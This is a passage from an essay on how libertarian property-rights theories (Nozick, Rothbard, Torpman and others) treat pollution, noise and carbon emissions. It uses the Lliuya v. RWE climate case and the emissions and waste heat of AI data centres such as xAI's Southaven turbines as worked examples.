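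Nozick adds that letting people cross others' boundaries as long as they pay compensation uses people as means and lets others upset their plans arbitrarily. Some injuries may be impossible to compensate, and a person who crosses a boundary cannot be sure he can afford the compensation.

Airport noise is more like the borrowed car than the broken arm, since neighbours resent the next flight but rarely dread it. People living near turbines may dread the exhaust. The NAACP's members in Southaven would lose under Rothbard's conditions because they have only fears to report. But Nozick counts pollution that reaches people's lungs as an effect on their property, so under his theory widespread fear of the exhaust would be a reason to ban it, not just charge for it. He did not draw this conclusion himself.

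### Why he does not forbid every crossing without consent

If the law punished every boundary crossing without consent, nobody could be sure of avoiding punishment, because even careful people cause accidents. Nozick sets accidents aside and considers people who know that their acts will cross a boundary. Sometimes they can't get consent because they can't identify the victim or can't reach him, as when he is spending six months in a monastery under a vow of silence. In other cases they could get consent, but getting it would cost more than the act's benefit.

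Nozick would therefore permit a crossing for payment when it arouses no general fear, when bargaining beforehand is impossible or very expensive, and when the benefits are great. He admits that he has no precise rule for how expensive the bargaining or how great the benefits must be, and he denies that efficiency alone is enough. If a victim can be reached but refuses to sell, his refusal does not make bargaining impossible in Nozick's sense.

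### Whether an activity can pay its way

Nozick thinks banning all pollution would forbid too much. He would permit a polluting activity if its benefits exceed its costs, including the costs of the pollution. His test is whether the activity could "pay its way", meaning that the people who benefit would be willing to pay enough to compensate everyone it harms. Anyone who wants to save a worthy activity that fails the test can donate to it.

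Suppose an airline replaces quiet planes with noisier ones, and 1,000 nearby houses fall in value from $400,000 to $340,000 each. Soundproofing a house costs $25,000 and brings its value back up to $370,000. Nozick would have the airline pay for the soundproofing and the remaining $30,000 loss, which comes to $55,000 a house, or $55 million in all. The airline may fly the noisier planes if they are worth more than that to the passengers; otherwise it must go back to the quiet ones.

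Nozick thinks it fairest to charge these costs to the people who fly, rather than leave them with the homeowners or spread them over all taxpayers. Economists often call a change efficient if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. Nozick requires the winners to actually pay, because otherwise the homeowners would bear the costs of other people's flights.

Rothbard denies that anyone has a right to the market value of his property. Compensating homeowners for a fall in house prices is consistent with this, because the fall only measures the harm done by noise that crosses the property boundary. Nozick likewise holds that the law may not forbid an act just because it makes others worse off.

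Nozick still gives the airport better terms than the rest of the chapter allows. The airport knows where its neighbours live, so it could ask for their consent, and he does not say why it need not. He might answer that bargaining with 1,000 owners is too expensive when each can hold out for most of the gain. But holding out is a way of refusing, and he has said that an owner's refusal does not excuse crossing the owner's boundary. The airport also pays only for the loss in property value, although he has argued that people who use someone's property as a dump should pay the market price.

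### The noise at Southaven

xAI's gas turbines at Southaven, where residents have sued over the noise, provide a documented case. Nozick died in 2002 and did not discuss data centres, so the figures and verdict here are only an illustration of his test.

Suppose the noise takes $20,000 off the value of each of 2,000 homes, a total of $40 million. If the first 27 turbines ran at 495 megawatts all year, they would generate about 4.3 billion kilowatt-hours, so compensating every homeowner would cost less than one cent per kilowatt-hour generated that year. xAI could probably afford that. The noise would then pass Nozick's test. xAI could keep the turbines running as long as it paid the neighbours, whereas under Rothbard's rule one neighbour with a good case could have them shut down.

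That verdict covers only the noise, but Nozick's test includes all of the pollution. Damage to people's lungs is much harder to price than a house.

Property values also reflect only part of the harm done by noise. A tenant loses as much sleep as a homeowner, but the landlord loses the income when rents fall. An owner who means to stay in her house for life may not care about its sale price, but she still wants to sleep. Full compensation, as Nozick defines it, would have to cover both the tenant and the lifelong owner.

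Market compensation might be far higher than either amount. xAI wanted electricity quickly, and if its neighbours had been able to refuse permission in 2025, they could have asked for a share of what the company gained by starting early.

### Twenty cents from everyone

Nozick thinks ordinary lawsuits are enough when pollution costs each victim a lot. He then imagines a polluter who imposes a cost of 20 cents on every person in the United States. With today's population of about 340 million, the total is $68 million. Prices have risen more than sixfold since 1974, so the equivalent today would be about $1.30 each, or more than $400 million in total.

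No victim will sue over a loss of 20 cents, since filing a civil case in a federal court costs around $400. If 1,000 polluters each cause everyone a 20-cent loss, each person loses $200 and the country loses $68 billion, but suing any one polluter would still cost a victim more than it could recover. Nozick attributes such pollution to the cost of enforcing property rights, which keeps victims from defending what they own, and not to private property, which people often blame.

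He suggests a group suit. Any lawyer could sue on behalf of the general public and would have to give a share of the award to every member who claimed it. The lawyer would live on the unclaimed money and on the earnings from money claimed late. Others would see the profits and go into business as "public's agents", who would charge each client a yearly fee and collect all the pollution payments due to him.

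The scheme is better at making polluters pay than at compensating victims. If one person in 100 claimed his 20 cents, the claimants would receive a total of $680,000 and the lawyer would keep more than $67 million. The agents would help more victims get compensation when there are many polluters, because a client might well pay a small fee to collect $200.

Group suits could also help where the court knows how many people a polluter has injured but not which ones, as in the earlier example of the asthma patients. Without first buying anyone's claim, a lawyer acting for all 110 patients could recover damages for ten injuries. Each patient would receive one eleventh of what someone known to be injured would get, so most of the money would go to people the plant had not injured.

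A libertarian might object that the lawyer is suing on other people's claims, which some of those people might prefer to drop. Nozick does not explain what gives the lawyer this authority. He offers the scheme only to show that an arrangement of this kind is possible. He calls tradable pollution permits elegant but regrets that a central authority would have to decide how much pollution to allow. Under his own scheme, courts would have to put a price on the damage, which he thinks they could do at least as well as a government bureaucracy.

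### The grey-green sky

Nozick limits all of this to effects on things that people own, such as houses, clothing and lungs. He admits that nothing in his discussion rules out sending pollution high above everyone's property and turning the sky a murky grey-green, though he thinks this would be undesirable. He also refuses to treat changing the colour of the sky as dumping something on other people's eyes.

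The omission gives polluters an odd incentive to build taller chimneys. A factory owner who does so may no longer owe his neighbours anything, even if he emits as much as before, as long as the smoke stays above their property. He becomes liable again if the smoke comes down and reaches someone's lungs, but owes nothing under the rule for pollution if it only spoils the view or hides the stars.

It also leaves out any harm that reaches people through something they do not own, such as the open sea or the upper atmosphere. Elsewhere in the book, Nozick uses his version of the Lockean proviso to limit what people may do with unowned things, but he does not apply it to the sky here.

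### Trivial pollution and strong rights

Sobel argues that the problem arises even with harms far smaller than airport noise. He imagines a pollutant from driving, mowing lawns and making toasters whose only effect is to make people itch once a year. On the view he attacks, a self-owner's rights are equally strong whether an infringement hurts a lot or hardly at all. Nozick describes a tradition in which stealing even a penny or a pin violates someone's rights.

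Libertarians have good reason to want rights of this kind, because they can then reject a tax on a millionaire without asking whether he will miss the money. But if the right against an itch is as strong as the right against losing a kidney, then mowing a lawn that makes a neighbor itch needs as strong a justification as taking a stranger's spare kidney. Most industry and transport would have to stop, and perhaps most uses of fire. Sobel finds it strange that a theory named after liberty would leave people so little freedom.

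The philosopher Peter Railton had raised the problem earlier, in *Locke, Stock, and Peril* (1985). He argues that Lockean natural rights, which people usually associate with laissez-faire, would severely restrict freedom if applied consistently to pollution. He thinks that attempts to soften the theory usually create more problems than they solve. A contributor to the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2018) reports that Railton takes Lockean rights to forbid even boundary crossings that nobody could have foreseen, but replies that most such objections come from the critics' conception of self-ownership and not from the rights themselves.

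Nozick would let the itch continue in exchange for a small payment. Sobel sees advantages in this, since small harms cost little to compensate and no one has to accept a loss for the benefit of others. But if others may override a right for a fee, its owner no longer has control, only a guarantee that he will end up as satisfied as before. Nozick defines ownership as the right to decide what happens to a thing, and he objects to redistributive taxation because it makes other people part-owners of the taxpayer. Sobel points out that strangers who may cross the boundary of someone's body for a fee have also become part-owners of that body.

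Payment also fails if someone will not take the money. Sobel gives the example of a very rich man, like Howard Hughes, who cares little for the products of industry and is terrified of contaminants. No payment, or only an extravagant one, would make up for a trace of pollution in his air. If a factory cannot fully compensate him, his fears could shut it down even though it hardly affects him.

Nozick's airport example suggests an answer, though he doesn't give it. He measures the loss by the price of the house, which depends on what ordinary buyers think of the noise. By that measure, Hughes would receive the same sum as the man next door, and the factory could stay open. But Hughes would be worse off by his own preferences, so he would not be fully compensated. The same would be true of Rothbard's farmer, who would not give up his orchard for less than $1 million. Nozick has to choose between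 compensating victims by their own preferences and setting payments that polluters can afford.

### Weaker rights

The left-libertarians Vallentyne, Hillel Steiner and Michael Otsuka wrote a joint defence of self-ownership that, as Sobel reports, faces the same difficulty. If self-ownership is as strong as logic permits, a man who puts out a dangerous fire violates someone's rights when a chip of stone flies a hundred yards and lightly flicks her hand. They therefore suggest four possible exceptions, which a libertarian may combine as he likes:

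- the chance of touching anyone was very small;
- the harm is trivial;
- nobody could reasonably have foreseen the harm; or
- the benefits to others are enormous, such as averting a social catastrophe.

Sobel replies that the third exception concerns whether the man is to blame, not whether he crossed a boundary. The woman could still duck or shield herself. The second exception would allow people to take one another's pens and pins. Under any fixed threshold, a tiny increase in harm can turn a permissible act into a full violation, while many acts just below the threshold can together do serious damage without infringing anyone's rights. The twenty-cent polluter would probably violate no one's rights, because he does only trivial harm to each person.

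Otsuka's own view gives people a strong right not to be intentionally used as a means, and a right to the income from their minds and bodies. Polluters usually don't use anyone in this sense, since they would be just as happy if the smoke blew out to sea. But Sobel points out that a man who blows up his own house, knowing the blast will maim his neighbour, is not using the neighbour either. A theory of self-ownership must give the neighbour some protection against side effects.

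Sobel would instead let the strength of a right vary with the harm done by infringing it. Purely as an illustration, he suggests that an infringement must produce at least 20 times as much social good as harm. People could then borrow a tennis racket without permission to save a life, but not take a kidney. By that standard, the twenty-cent polluter would need to produce benefits of about $1.4 billion. Bryan (2020), in *Duty-Sensitive Self-Ownership*, also tries to keep a special authority over one's own body without making it as strict as usual.

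In *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem*, Sobel warns libertarians that if small harms and large benefits excuse pollution, they also excuse taking money from people who will hardly miss it and giving it to people in serious need. The argument succeeds against anyone who allows trivial harm without payment. It is weaker against Nozick, who requires polluters to compensate for the loss, because a government that fully compensated every taxpayer would not be redistributing anything.

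### Elbow room

Eric Mack, a libertarian philosopher, denies that trivial pollution crosses a boundary. A man who starts his car or lights a barbecue sends some smoke next door. If that violated his neighbour's rights, he could hardly use his own property, so Mack holds that any sensible account of rights must leave people some "elbow room" to exercise them. On this view, rights against real intrusions can stay as strong as before. Sobel replies that the view depends entirely on which restrictions leave people too little room.

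Zwolinski (2014), in *Libertarianism and Pollution*, finds that none of the attempts by Rothbard, Nozick and Mack entirely succeeds, though all three seek a principle of "live and let live". On Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2014), he traces the phrase to Baron Bramwell's opinion in the English case *Bamford v. Turnley* (1862), in which a man burned bricks on his land and his neighbour sued over the smoke. Bramwell thought that people must put up with the ordinary uses of nearby land, because each neighbour causes about as much of that trouble as he suffers. The brick kilns were not an ordinary use, and the neighbour won. Bramwell also argued that a railway benefits the public only if its gains are large enough to compensate those who lose by it, which is very close to Nozick's test.

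Live and let live makes sense when the harm is mutual. If 1,000 neighbours each cause the others 20 cents' worth of smoke damage, the compensation payments cancel out and only the legal costs remain. Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, criticises Nozick for treating each risky or polluting act as a separate matter between two people, when nearly everyone both causes such risks and bears them. He would judge public rules by their overall results and probably use democratic procedures to decide who makes them. Zwolinski, in *Libertarianism and pollution*, an essay for the Institute of Economic Affairs, also predicts that a solution would move libertarians away from Rothbard and Nozick, towards the more moderate liberalism of Adam Smith, David Hume and Friedrich Hayek.

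Some vagueness may be tolerable. *Boundary Problems and Self-Ownership* (Flanigan 2020) argues that a theory of self-ownership need not define each of its concepts precisely, and that counterintuitive results do not refute its justification. Courts already decide noise cases under a vague standard. But a more precise definition of noise would not resolve Hughes's case, because he knows exactly what he objects to and still refuses to be paid.

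The people of Southaven have a stronger claim under the live-and-let-live principle than Hughes does. xAI sends them far more noise than they send back, and running dozens of gas turbines is not an ordinary use of land near homes. Mack's elbow room would protect the residents' barbecues and lawnmowers, but not turbine noise that keeps them awake.

The polluter who does twenty cents of harm to each of 340 million people is a harder case for Mack. This polluter affects each person no more than a barbecue does, so if a court looks at one victim at a time, he has crossed no boundary and owes nothing for $68 million of harm. Mack could reply that people need elbow room only for the ordinary business of living, which doesn't include running a factory that affects so many strangers. But then the court would have to count the polluter's victims before it could decide whether he had wronged any of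 them.

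## Carbon dioxide and the problem of many small contributors

The noise of a gas turbine fades within a few miles, but its carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere. In 2015 Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide from Huaraz in Peru, sued the German power company RWE, claiming its emissions were helping to melt a glacier above his house. He relied on ordinary property law rather than a climate statute, so his suit resembles the kind Rothbard would allow. He lost in 2025, but only because he could not prove that a flood was likely enough.

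### Lliuya v. RWE

Lliuya's house stands about 25 kilometres from Palcacocha, a glacial lake behind a natural wall of rubble. In 1941 the wall broke, and the flood destroyed much of Huaraz and killed several thousand people. The authorities have since built two dams and installed siphons, but in 2016 the lake held 17.4 million cubic metres of water, more than before the disaster. Lliuya feared that ice or rock would fall into it and send a wave over the dams.

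Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims* explains that the German Civil Code lets an owner demand that anyone who interferes with his property, or is about to, remove the interference or pay for its removal. Lliuya asked RWE to pay part of the cost of lowering the lake, in proportion to its share of the world's emissions. He did not ask it to stop emitting. CMS's *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action* puts the cost of the works at about €3.5 million. Lliuya first estimated RWE's share at 0.47%, or roughly €17,000, and later at 0.38%, or about €13,000.

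A court in Essen dismissed the suit in 2016. According to the law firm Ashurst, the judges reasoned that the flood risk would remain even if RWE had emitted nothing, and that nobody could trace a particular harm to one company once all the emissions had mixed.

The appeal court, the Oberlandesgericht Hamm (2025), disagreed. It held that RWE would be liable if Lliuya's account of the science was true, because the danger to the house would be smaller without RWE's emissions. It also found that a large power company could have foreseen the warming by the mid-1960s.

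RWE argued that its share, 0.38% of industrial carbon dioxide since 1965, was too small to matter. The court converted that figure to just under 0.24% of all carbon dioxide. The judges compared RWE's share with those of other emitters rather than with the total. On Lliuya's figures, no emitter in the world accounted for as much as 3.6%, and RWE ranked 23rd of the 81 largest, with about a tenth of the biggest emitter's share.

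A libertarian could accept much of the rest of the ruling. The court asked only whether the result of RWE's conduct conflicted with Lliuya's rights as an owner, not whether RWE had behaved badly. It held that official permits do not oblige third parties to put up with damage, and that people in Peru do not have to tolerate it for the sake of Germany's electricity supply. Rothbard takes the same view of permits and of appeals to the public interest.

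The suit failed on the evidence about the lake. The court would consider only floods that might happen within 30 years, and its experts concluded that a wave big enough to reach the house comes about once in 3,000 years. The chance of at least one such wave in 30 years is therefore about 1%. Even if one came, the water at the house would be at most 20 centimetres deep and would not endanger the building.

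An expert for Lliuya put the chance of a large rockfall into the lake at over 30%, but the court's experts objected that he had extrapolated from the Alps without examining the local rock. Lliuya's other experts had suggested requiring a flood risk of about 10%. The court dismissed the appeal without deciding whether RWE's emissions had helped melt the glacier.

RWE warned in *Hamm Higher Regional Court rejects Peruvian plaintiff's appeal as unfounded* (2025) that such liability would have "unforeseeable consequences for Germany as an industrial location". *Klimaklage gegen RWE*, a briefing by the German parliament's research service, advises large emitters, their insurers and their lenders to check whether they need to set money aside.

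Other plaintiffs are suing over losses that have already happened, so they do not have to prove that a disaster is coming. Thirty-nine Pakistani farmers are seeking damages from RWE and the cement maker Heidelberg Materials for the 2022 floods, according to EconoTimes' *Sindh Farmers Take German Emitters to Court Over 2022 Flood Losses*. Lliuya's lawyer, Roda Verheyen, has a new climate suit before the regional court in Heidelberg, Jendrischik (2026) reports in *Roda Verheyen bekommt Deutschen Umweltpreis 2026*.

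A US judge has let a woman sue oil companies over her mother's death in the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave (Clark, 2026, *Judge advances first wrongful death lawsuit against oil industry*). A federal court struck down a New York law that charged fossil fuel producers for climate damage (Drugmand, 2026, *Court Deals A Blow To New York's Climate Superfund Law*). Rothbard would have welcomed that result, because the law charged producers without requiring a victim to prove his case. A pending Supreme Court decision may settle whether such lawsuits can continue (Law360, *High Court Case Looms Over State Climate Superfund Fights*).

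### Why carbon dioxide is a hard case

Nobody can see or smell carbon dioxide at outdoor concentrations, so under Rothbard's sensory test, emitting it is lawful until someone proves that it did harm. But the Hamm court noted that while RWE releases harmless molecules in Europe, water and mud threaten to enter Lliuya's property in Peru. A flood is tangible, so the sensory test may not protect RWE, and the main question is whether RWE would have caused the flood.

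That is hard to answer because carbon dioxide mixes throughout the atmosphere. A neighbour of the Southaven turbines can use wind records to show that the exhaust reached his house, but the carbon dioxide over Huaraz comes from every country. The Hamm court saw that this mixing could also help the plaintiff. In 1987 a German forest owner lost a suit over acid rain, partly because nobody could tell whose fumes the wind had carried to his trees. The route doesn't matter for carbon dioxide, because a tonne warms the glacier by the same amount wherever someone emits it. The only open question is how much each emitter contributed.

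Each contribution may still make no difference to whether harm occurs. Suppose all human emissions together have raised a lake by ten metres, and one company is responsible for 0.24% of that, or 2.4 centimetres. If a wave tops the dam by half a metre, the city would have flooded even without the company's contribution. The same is true of every emitter with a similar share, although together they caused the flood. If the wave tops the dam by only one centimetre, removing any one of these contributions would have prevented the flood.

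The Hamm court avoided this problem by treating the danger itself as the interference, since every emission makes the danger a little greater. That reasoning works when the plaintiff wants money to prevent a flood, but the Pakistani farmers want damages for a flood that has already happened, so a defendant can reply that their fields would have flooded even without its emissions.

The victims emit carbon dioxide too. Lliuya breathes, cooks and presumably rides in cars, so he might owe other people something, though far less than RWE does.

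### Torpman's argument

The philosopher Olle Torpman (2021), in *Libertarianism, Climate Change, and Individual Responsibility*, argues that the non-aggression principle forbids most of what people in rich countries emit, even if no single person's emissions do any harm. His argument has five steps:

1. Any physical effect of one person's act on another's body or property is a boundary crossing, however small.
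2. Everyone's carbon dioxide reaches other people, so emitting it crosses their boundaries.
3. A person who freely does something consents to others doing the same. Everyone emits the amount needed to stay alive, so everyone consents to these "subsistence emissions".
4. People who emit no more than that have not consented to anyone's larger emissions.
5. Nothing else justifies the larger emissions, though emitters may be able to continue if they offset them.

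The first step is the strict view that Sobel attacks with his example of the yearly itch. Torpman rejects Rothbard's sensory test on the grounds that it would permit molesting a sleeping person who never finds out. That is unfair to Rothbard, who applies the test to smoke, gas and radiation, not to touching someone. Torpman's other example, secretly exposing people to nuclear radiation, is a stronger objection, because Rothbard would let those people sue only once they could prove an injury.

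The second step is physically sound. Once one tonne of carbon dioxide has mixed through the atmosphere, it adds roughly 1.5 million molecules to every breath, ignoring what the oceans and plants absorb. But those molecules do nothing to the person who inhales them. If inhaling them is the crossing, Torpman has found an infringement that would exist even if the planet never warmed. If the crossing is instead the flood or the heatwave, he has to connect it to a particular emitter, which is the problem he meant to avoid.

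The philosopher John Broome estimates that the yearly emissions of one person in a rich country shorten other people's lives by a few days in total. This loss falls unevenly. If three days were spread evenly over eight billion people, each would lose about 30 millionths of a second, and no one could reasonably complain. In fact, most people lose nothing they would notice, while a few lose a house or die, and nobody can say which emitter's contribution caused it.

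The third step conflicts with Torpman's own account of consent. He says an action counts as consent only if the person acts freely and knows what they are doing. No one breathes or eats by choice in this sense, and many of the poorest people may never have heard of greenhouse gases. Nozick, whom Torpman quotes in a footnote, thought "tacit consent isn't worth the paper it is not written on". Torpman can still permit subsistence emissions because people can't avoid them, but then he doesn't need the claim about consent.

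Torpman needs the idea of consent to explain why larger emissions are sometimes permissible, but it has odd results. He admits that if everyone emitted more than they needed, everyone would have consented to everyone else's emissions. A villager who buys a motorcycle would then lose part of his claim against people who already have one, even though the warming threatens his house as much as before. Torpman also accepts that if one person lives with zero net emissions, everyone else who can do so must do the same.

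For the fifth step, he argues that the usual excuses don't cover driving for pleasure, because it is avoidable, averts no catastrophe, defends nobody, and has effects on the climate that are now foreseeable. He rejects Nozick's rule that a person may cross a boundary and pay afterwards, since a duty to compensate for a wrong does not make the wrong permissible. Emitters also cannot pay the dead or work out how much they owe each living person.

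He also denies that Mack's "elbow room" covers these emissions, because a ban on them would still leave people free to live. But Mack wants people to be able to use their property, not just to live, and someone allowed to burn fuel only to survive can do very little with a car, a workshop or a second room.

Offsetting means removing as much carbon dioxide as one emits or paying someone else to emit that much less. Torpman doubts that it undoes the crossing, because a flight emits its carbon dioxide in hours while a tree takes years to absorb it, and different people may breathe the gas in the meantime. This objection matters only if the wrong is making people breathe the gas; if the wrong is warming the climate, reliably removing the gas within a few years undoes nearly all of it. The removal leaves Lliuya about where he was, whereas a burglar who repairs a stranger's door does not help his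 victim. Torpman thinks offsetting could remove people's reasons to object, provided that the reduction would not have happened anyway.

Critics say his theory would have forbidden the Industrial Revolution, since when the first factory opened there were no other factory owners whose conduct implied consent. He replies that early factories changed the climate very little and that people who chose to work in them consented to their emissions. He concedes that soot, lead and sulphur from the factories wronged other neighbours, and concludes that industry should have developed without violating anyone's rights.

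### Tying an emitter to a victim

By Rothbard's standard of proof, the court in Essen was right, and the Hamm court was wrong to hold that contributing to a danger could be enough for liability. A follower of Rothbard can accept that human emissions warm the planet and still say nobody has shown that RWE, rather than the other emitters, would flood Lliuya's house.

This reply proves less than it seems to. In the earlier asthma example, a court cannot tell whom the power plant injured. In the lake case, the court knows who the victim is and that RWE's gas acted on the glacier, but not whether RWE's part was ever decisive. If a thousand men each put a pebble on a roof until it collapsed, it would be strange to hold none of them liable because no single pebble was heavy enough to bring it down.

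Rothbard holds that if robbers act together, each is liable for the whole loss, since otherwise a robber could reduce what he owes by recruiting more accomplices. If people commit separate wrongs, the victim must sue each one for his own part. Power companies burn coal independently, so under this rule RWE could not be held liable for all the damage from a flood. Lliuya asked only for RWE's own share, so his claim fits the rule, although his evidence would not satisfy Rothbard.

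Rothbard is also strict about class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of many. He would have a suit bind only the victims who chose to join it, and each would have to prove his own injury. A California court reasoned similarly in 1971 when it stopped one man from suing 293 companies and cities over smog on behalf of more than seven million residents of Los Angeles County, because the residents' injuries differed too much. Under Rothbard's rules, nobody could sue on behalf of humanity, whereas one of Nozick's "public's agents" might.

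RWE might have another defence under Rothbard's theory, though he did not discuss it. Its power stations were emitting carbon dioxide before Lliuya's parents bought the land and built on it in 1984, so it could claim to have homesteaded an easement. But such an easement covers only the effect that already existed. A factory that emits the same amount of smoke every year leaves the air next door about as dirty as before, whereas carbon dioxide accumulates. Even if RWE's emissions stayed constant, its contribution to the warming would keep growing and would soon exceed anything it had homesteaded.

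### What would happen if a plaintiff won

Since Rothbard allows injunctions, a homeowner in the Andes who proved his case against RWE could shut down its coal-fired power stations and then do the same to every other large emitter. Millions of people with houses near glaciers or coasts could bring the same suit, and only one of them would have to refuse to settle. Rothbard's rules would therefore either give climate victims no remedy or let any one of them shut down most of the world's industry.

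RWE raised a milder version of this worry in Hamm, where it warned of lawsuits by everyone against everyone. The court agreed that every emitter of carbon dioxide is a source of the interference, but held that the law covers only significant contributions. It compared the average German's 10.3 tonnes a year with RWE's 164 million tonnes in 2013, a ratio of about 1 to 16 million.

Libertarians cannot easily use that filter. The economist David Friedman, whom Torpman quotes, wants property rules that forbid machine-gun bullets but not flashlights or single molecules of carbon dioxide, and asks how anyone could draw that line in principle. A rule that counted only significant crossings would exempt ordinary people, but it would make rights depend on how much harm an act does.

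A court could also limit the remedy to payment. Lliuya asked only for money, and the Hamm court distinguished his suit from one in Munich, where the plaintiffs wanted to ban the production of combustion engines. Nozick's rule of compensation would also limit the remedy to payment. But no one can compensate people whom a heatwave has killed, so payment is at best a partial answer.

In *Free Markets, Property Rights and Climate Change* (2011), the economist Graham Dawson proposes to abolish carbon taxes and emissions trading and rely on lawsuits alone. People who believe that warming threatens their property could sue the users of fossil fuels. Lliuya's case is a fair test of that idea, and it is discouraging because a claim for about €13,000 took almost ten years and a judicial visit to the Andes. Victims could afford such suits only by pooling many claims or finding a sponsor.

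Dan Shahar, in *Justice and Climate Change* (2009), is more doubtful that rights can address climate change. He writes, in a passage that Torpman quotes, that much of the concern about it "cannot be reconciled with a rights-oriented paradigm". A libertarian court can protect a house in Huaraz, but the death of a coral reef that nobody owned or used violates nobody's rights. Rights are also hard to enforce for people not yet born, because they can't sue while the emitters are alive. A libertarian who accepts Shahar's point can still support Lliuya, but has to give up some of the aims of climate policy.

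### Attribution studies

Scientists have recently become better able to connect particular emitters to the harm victims suffer. Columbia Law School distinguishes research that links warming to human emissions, research that assigns shares of those emissions to companies, and research that links the warming to particular disasters. Newer studies combine these by simulating the climate with and without one company's emissions.

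Quilcaille and colleagues' *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* (2025) covers 213 heatwaves between 2000 and 2023 and 180 large producers of fossil fuels and cement. It found that each producer's emissions alone were enough to make 16 to 53 of the heatwaves possible, depending on the producer. Those heatwaves would have been virtually impossible without warming. Callahan and Mankin's *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (2025) estimates that emissions linked to Chevron caused $791 billion to $3.6 trillion in losses from extreme heat between 1991 and 2020.

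These studies answer the objection that one company's emissions are too small to have a measurable effect. They also start from the physics of how the gas traps heat, rather than only reporting a correlation. Rothbard would still have grounds to reject a claim based on them, because the upper estimate for Chevron is more than four times the lower one and neither identifies a person who would otherwise have kept his crop or survived. A court that accepted the method could award the lower figure, but would still have to divide the money among the victims.

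The share assigned to a company also depends on how one counts. The Pakistani farmers put RWE's share of industrial emissions at 0.68%, while Lliuya had put it at 0.38%.

It is also unclear who the emitter is. The figures for oil companies include fuel that their customers burned. By Rothbard's reasoning about car manufacturers, Chevron would owe nothing for petrol burned by motorists. That reasoning would not excuse RWE, which burned its own coal. The same question arises in a German farmer's suit against Volkswagen, which Greenpeace's *Am Oberlandesgericht Hamm* (2025) describes. The farmer appealed to the court that had decided Lliuya's appeal.

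### The share of an AI company

The IEA estimated in 2025 that generating electricity for data centres released about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, when they used about 415 terawatt-hours annually. That is roughly 430 grams per kilowatt-hour. At the same intensity, the 485 terawatt-hours they used in 2025 would have released about 210 million tonnes, or 0.55% of the Global Carbon Project's figure of 38 billion tonnes for all fossil emissions that year. If AI uses between 25% and 43% of data centres' electricity, its share of fossil emissions is between 0.14% and 0.24%. These figures exclude emissions from making chips and constructing buildings.

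xAI's plant at Southaven shows how one company compares. At 550 grams per kilowatt-hour, a rough figure for gas turbines that do not reuse their exhaust heat, its first 27 turbines would emit about 2.4 million tonnes if they ran all year.

| Emitter | Carbon dioxide per year | Compared with RWE in 2013 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average German | 10.3 tonnes | 1/16,000,000 |
| First 27 turbines at Southaven, running all year | 2.4 million tonnes | about 1/70 |
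| RWE in 2013 | 164 million tonnes | 1 |
| All data centres in 2025 | 210 million tonnes | 1.3 |

Several of the Hamm court's holdings would count against xAI. RWE was answerable for power stations run by subsidiaries it controlled, so xAI could not avoid responsibility on the ground that a subsidiary owns the Southaven site. A company founded in 2023 cannot say that global warming was unforeseeable, and a permit from Mississippi would not bind a homeowner in Peru.

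xAI would probably win on the size of its contribution. The court counted RWE's emissions since 1965, and fossil fuels have released roughly 1,400 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in that time. A year of the 27 turbines adds less than 0.0002% to that total. xAI's share of the works at Palcacocha would be about €6, and the turbines would need more than 2,000 years to match the share that Lliuya attributed to RWE. All the world's data centres together would match it in about 25 years at their 2025 rate. The court set no minimum share, but it would hardly call €6 significant.

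Most AI companies are less exposed to liability than xAI because they buy electricity from the grid. Rothbard would hold the power company responsible, since it burns the fuel. The Hamm court was willing to consider who caused an emission, who controlled it and who profited from it. A data centre operator profits from the electricity, but it does not decide whether the power station burns coal. Buying from the grid therefore leaves most of the legal risk with the utility, which can raise its prices to cover the cost.

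Torpman would judge AI more severely, because his theory grants no minimum share and few people need a chatbot to survive. On his theory, emissions from training and running AI models violate the rights of everyone who lives at subsistence level, unless someone offsets those emissions. He holds individuals responsible, not companies, so users would bear part of the blame. A hospital that uses AI to find tumours would have a better excuse than someone making pictures for fun, even if both used the same amount of electricity.

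## Waste heat, from one data centre to the whole planet

An AI company could avoid most complaints about carbon dioxide by switching to nuclear power, but its data centres would still turn nearly all their electricity into heat. At present only people nearby could notice this waste heat, but if computing kept growing long enough, the heat would warm the whole planet. Under Rothbard's rules, someone living next to a data centre in Phoenix has a fairly good case, while the victims of planetary heating might not be able to prove theirs until it was too late.

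### Warming around data centres

In the summer and autumn of 2025, researchers at Arizona State University fixed fast-reacting thermometers to cars and drove them around four data centres near Phoenix. They used several cars at once to compare the air upwind and downwind of each site. The downwind air was 1.3 to 1.6 °F (0.7 to 0.9 °C) warmer on average and at times as much as 4 °F (2.2 °C) warmer, according to ASU News' *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) and Question of Cities' *Data Center Waste Heat as an Emerging Urban Thermal Hazard*. The researchers could detect the warming up to a third of a mile from the sites.

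The data centres ranged from 36 to 169 megawatts. Their cooling systems blow out air 8 to 14 °C hotter than the surroundings. David Sailor, who led the study, says one data centre can give off more heat than 40,000 households.

A simple calculation gives about as much warming as Sailor found. If 169 megawatts of heat mixes into a stream of air 500 metres wide and 100 metres deep, moving at two metres per second, the air warms by about 1.4 °C. The wind also picks up heat from roofs and car parks as it crosses a site, so the servers may not account for the whole difference. The study covers only four sites in one very hot city, though Sailor expects further measurements to show larger effects.

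Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues (2026), in *The data heat island effect*, report much more widespread warming. They used 20 years of satellite data on land surface temperature, on a grid of 500-metre squares, and compared the temperature at each site around the time its data centre opened with the site's average over the preceding years. They excluded sites in dense cities, leaving more than 6,700 data points. The surface warmed by about 2 °C on average when a data centre opened, with a range of 0.3 to 9.1 °C. They found warming of 1 °C as far as 4.5 kilometres away and some effect up to 10 kilometres away, and 343 million people live within that distance.

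Masley, a blogger, argues that the satellites mostly detected hot roofs and car parks. On a sunny day these can be 20 °C hotter than the grass they replaced. If they cover a tenth of a 500-metre square, the average for the square rises by 2 °C even though the rest of the ground is no warmer.

Masley also calculates that the servers' heat is too weak to explain the result. If a 100-megawatt data centre sent all its heat into the ground within 1.6 kilometres, each square metre would receive about 12.5 watts. The warming that Marinoni and colleagues report at that distance would require at least 15 watts. Most of the heat rises or blows away, so Masley thinks it explains at most 1% to 3% of the warming. He says he cannot explain why the temperature jumps when a data centre opens, even though construction takes many months.

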